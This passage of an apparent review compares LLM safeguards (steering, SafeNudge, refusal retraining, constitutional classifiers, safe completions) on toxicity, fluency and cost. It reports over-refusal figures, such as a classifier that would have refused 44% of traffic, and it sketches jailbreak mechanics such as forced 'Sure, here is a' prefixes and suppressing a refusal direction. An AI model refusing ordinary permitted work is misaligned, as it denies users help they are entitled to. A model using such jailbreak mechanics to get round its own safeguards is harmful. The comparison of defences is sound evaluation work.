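| Qwen-7B, 36 heads | 10 | 0.382 | 14.36 | 1.94 |

LLaMA and Mistral came close to zero toxicity only when their text had become largely incoherent. Part of that drop in toxicity probably came from the incoherence rather than from detoxification, since a classifier rarely flags gibberish as toxic. Qwen stayed fluent, but doubling the steering strength didn't make it any less toxic, so its fluency isn't evidence that strong steering can be harmless.

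Two people rated 60 outputs from LLaMA-3-8B at the recommended setting, without knowing which method had produced each text. Average fluency fell from 1.89 to 1.79, while the toxicity rating fell from 0.240 to 0.184, a difference of about three outputs in 60. Both effects are small, and 60 outputs are too few to establish either with much confidence.

### Intervening in mid-reply

SafeNudge, a method by Fonseca and colleagues, uses a classifier to check a reply as the model writes it, and intervenes only when the classifier's score for unsafe text passes a threshold. It then inserts a hidden sentence in which the model apologises for almost giving an unsafe response and promises a safe one. After that, it repeats the last few words of the reply so that the text reads smoothly, and the model continues from there. In one example, a user asked for a website promoting conspiracy theories, and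 the model switched to designing one that debunks them.

The test simulated a successful jailbreak by forcing replies to 260 harmful requests to begin with a phrase such as "Sure, here is a". IFEval, the test of instruction-following, supplied 260 ordinary tasks. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a guard model called WildGuard judging safety:

| Safeguard | Unsafe replies | Perplexity | IFEval |
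|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.8% | 5.41 | 60.8% |
| SafeNudge with a small classifier | 45.0% | 6.59 | 55.0% |
| SafeNudge with WildGuard | 41.5% | 6.12 | 55.8% |
| Word-by-word steering (c-FUDGE) | 71.5% | 20.21 | 56.2% |
| Self-reflection | 21.5% | 17.16 | 48.5% |

SafeNudge prevented many more unsafe replies than word-by-word steering and affected perplexity far less. Self-reflection, in which the model reviews its finished reply and replaces it with a refusal if necessary, was much safer than either but did worst on the ordinary tasks. Its perplexity was also high, but that is a poor measure of its prose because many of its outputs were the same short refusal.

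The loss on IFEval is uncertain. The scores correspond to 158 completed tasks without a safeguard, and 143 and 145 with the two versions of SafeNudge. If the results were independent, the 95% interval for the larger loss would run from a gain of about 3 points to a loss of 14. An uncensored version of the same model completed three more tasks with SafeNudge and WildGuard than without protection, probably by chance.

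This table also uses WildGuard to score WildGuard's own results. With Llama Guard as the scorer, the small classifier did slightly better, with 25.0% unsafe replies against WildGuard's 27.3%.

SafeNudge slows generation mostly for ordinary users. During attacks, the version with WildGuard took 0.243 seconds per token, barely more than the 0.226 seconds without a safeguard, but on ordinary tasks it took 0.929 seconds. This is probably because SafeNudge intervenes only once per reply. Replies to attacks usually trigger it within the first 20 tokens, after which no more checking is needed, whereas harmless replies must be checked to the end.

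### Training for more reliable refusals

Coalson and Hong retrain the model instead. They start from the premise that a chat model's tendency to refuse depends heavily on one direction in its internal state, and that jailbreaks work largely by suppressing it. They find that direction, remove it, and train the model to refuse without it. They repeat this for ten rounds, each time removing every direction found so far, so the model ends up with several independent ways to refuse. Each round also has an objective that preserves the model's behaviour on harmless requests.

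The table shows each model before and after this training, with XSTest again measuring over-refusal:

| Model | Attack success rate | XSTest requests answered | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 14.2% → 1.0% | 72% → 46% | 6.0 → 5.5 |
| Llama3-8B | 10.9% → 0.5% | 98% → 92% | 6.4 → 6.1 |
| Gemma2-2B | 40.9% → 1.1% | 98% → 88% | 6.8 → 6.4 |
| Gemma2-9B | 47.5% → 4.6% | 100% → 76% | 6.8 → 6.5 |
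| Qwen2.5-14B | 28.5% → 1.1% | 94% → 96% | 7.0 → 7.1 |

Coalson and Hong conclude that greater robustness "need not compromise model performance". Their models answered 88.5% of benign requests on average, compared with 70.5% to 77.8% for models with rival defences. But the 88.5% averages results from XSTest with results from ordinary requests, which hardly any model refuses. On XSTest alone, the average fell from 92.4% to 79.6%. The training data also included 200 other XSTest prompts, so the models may refuse more often when a harmless request looks alarming in an unfamiliar way.

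Still, how much usefulness a model loses in such training seems to depend largely on how developers do it. When Coalson and Hong dropped the objective that protects harmless replies, Gemma2-2B answered only 40.8% of benign requests. With a strong version of that objective, the model answered 94.5%, while attack success rose only from 0.1% to 1.8%. Training on the model's own replies rather than another model's also helped, probably because the model didn't have to learn a new style along with the refusals.

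### Leaving the generator alone

A separate classifier doesn't change the replies it lets through, so it can't make them less fluent. Its drawbacks are blocked requests and extra computation. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which developed classifiers to stop people from using jailbreaks to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained one classifier to check requests and another to check replies. A language model generated the training examples by following a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The reply classifier scores the reply after every token and stops it if the score is too high, so a false alarm can leave a user with an incomplete answer.

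The first version was very safe but nearly unusable. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking it, and no submitted attack obtained adequate answers to all ten forbidden questions. However, it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. The researchers then expanded the list of permitted content, added more varied training examples and adjusted the thresholds. With the same list of forbidden subjects, the new version wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic and also did better on a sample of the earlier attacks. Its robustness is less certain because nobody had designed attacks against it, but refusals fell 25-fold, which suggests that most of the original refusals were avoidable.

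A narrower version, covering only chemical weapons, reduced the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to below 5%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. Running the classifiers added 23.7% to the computation required.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's successor system, which checks each reply together with the request. This makes coded language easier to recognise. To save computation, a linear probe screens every exchange first, and only suspicious ones go to a classifier that needs more computation. The probe is a simple formula applied to the internal state that the model has already computed while writing. A false alarm from the probe uses a little extra computation but doesn't block anyone.

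In a trial on real traffic that didn't affect users, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges. Some of those were presumably real attempts to get help with weapons, so the share of false alarms must be lower. Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold reduction in computation compared with their own intermediate design. That design used about 50% more computation than the previous generation, so the reduction relative to that generation would be about 27-fold. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, no participant found a method that obtained fully detailed answers to all eight test questions.

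An attacker may also get worse text. Cunningham and colleagues tried two jailbreaks that hide a request in fragments and disguise the reply. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one disguised format and 32.3% with the other. A safeguard can therefore reduce harm even when an attack gets past it, because the attacker receives less reliable answers.

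All these figures come from Anthropic. Most of the people who attacked the systems were outsiders, but the company chose the questions and graded the answers with its own models. Nobody else can check refusal rates on its private traffic. The results also may not apply to profanity. Few ordinary conversations resemble a request for weapons, but swearing appears in novels, quotations and friendly chat, so a profanity classifier would have to decide many more difficult cases.

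### Partial answers instead of refusals

A developer can also make a cautious model more useful by improving its safe replies. If a user asks for an obscene limerick about a neighbour's dog, the model can refuse, or it can write a funny one without the obscenities. OpenAI's safe-completion training, which Yuan and colleagues describe, encourages the second kind of reply. It penalises unsafe replies in proportion to their severity, based on the output rather than a guess about the user's intention.

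Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5, trained in this way, with o3, an earlier model trained to refuse. GPT-5 was safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, its remaining failures were less severe, and it was substantially more helpful. These are again the developer's own results. Part of the improvement between these production models could come from GPT-5 being newer, although the researchers report similar benefits in controlled experiments.

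*ALTSTEER* (2026) steers a model to decline a harmful request, explain why, and offer a constructive alternative. The paper contrasts this with SafeSteer, an earlier method that steers the model towards safe content on the same subject without refusing. The choice between these methods matters less for profanity than for weapons, because a clean version of the text is often most of what the user wanted.

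### Who bears the cost

A small change in average quality can hide a large loss for a small group, such as users who write in a dialect that a safeguard handles badly. Such losses are likely when a safeguard learns from toxicity classifiers, because these classifiers are biased against African American English and sentences that name a minority. Two 2021 studies, one by Welbl and colleagues and one by Albert Xu and colleagues, found that detoxification harmed text by or about minority groups more than other text.

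Later evidence mostly concerns refusals and filters rather than sentence quality. Al Hasan and Biswas, for example, found uneven refusal rates. Wang and colleagues warn that detoxification could censor marginalised voices, and Goyal and colleagues recommend human review to avoid removing harmless swearing, but both studies report their main fluency figures as averages over whole test sets.

Wang and colleagues' results do allow a rough comparison. One of their collections derives from ToxiGen, which consists of statements about social groups, while ParaDetox contains toxic sentences in general. Steering changed the average fluency ratings as follows:

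| Model | Text about social groups | General toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | +0.24 | −0.10 |
| Vicuna-7B | −0.22 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.16 | −0.13 |
| Qwen-7B | −0.20 | 0.00 |

Three of the four models lost more fluency on text about social groups, which fits the 2021 findings. But these differences are about as large as the variation in ratings between the two halves of the data, and the collections differ in more than their subject. The comparison also covers only text about minorities, not text in their dialects. A proper test would use sentences that differ only in group or dialect and report fluency separately for each.

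False alarms can also affect some professions more than others. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their classifiers' false alarms are more noticeable on chemistry questions. An increase of 0.38 points across all conversations could therefore be much larger for a chemistry teacher. A profanity filter would put novelists, translators of crime fiction and linguists in a similar position.

### What keeps the cost low

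A stronger base model may help, because it has more good alternatives when a safeguard blocks its most likely word. The best evidence is that Gemma held up better than GPT-2, but Goyal and colleagues point out that the two models also had different types of autoencoder. Size alone doesn't explain Coalson and Hong's results. After their training, the share of XSTest requests answered fell by 24 points for Gemma2-9B but by only 10 for the smaller Gemma2-2B. It didn't fall for Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model, but that was also the only one they trained by adjusting a small set of added parameters. When they tried that technique on Gemma2-9B, it answered 94.4% of benign requests, compared with 86.1% after full retraining, so the training method may matter more than the size of the model.

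The base model's safety training can also matter. SafeNudge relies on the model to switch to a safer reply after reading the hidden sentence. On the uncensored version of Llama, which had lost most of its tendency to refuse, unsafe replies fell only from 98.5% to 93.5%.

Intervening only when necessary also helps, though how a safeguard intervenes seems to matter more than how often. Dong and colleagues found that their system rejected 42% of candidates at the first token but only 5% after 25 tokens, so most later checks were unnecessary. In the toxicity test, checking at selected steps instead of every step cut the time by 29%. Perplexity barely changed (7.85 instead of 8.12), and toxicity was slightly higher. Even with a check at every token, perplexity was far below GeDi's 28.96, probably because Dong's system keeps the model's own candidates unless they are toxic. Selective checking lowered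 perplexity more, from 5.61 to 3.94, in a separate test of preventing a larger model from copying books.

Adapting the intervention to each text does not guarantee better writing. Wang and colleagues used similar examples to calculate a separate steering direction for each input. On LLaMA-3-8B, this lowered toxicity from 0.183 to 0.173, but perplexity rose from 13.02 to 14.76 and fluency fell from 1.74 to 1.69.

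A separate classifier with a well-chosen threshold has the smallest measured downside for ordinary users, flagging one exchange in 2,000. Only Anthropic's own report supports that figure. The studies of steering and retraining also come from the methods' own developers, but they use openly available models, so other researchers can repeat them.
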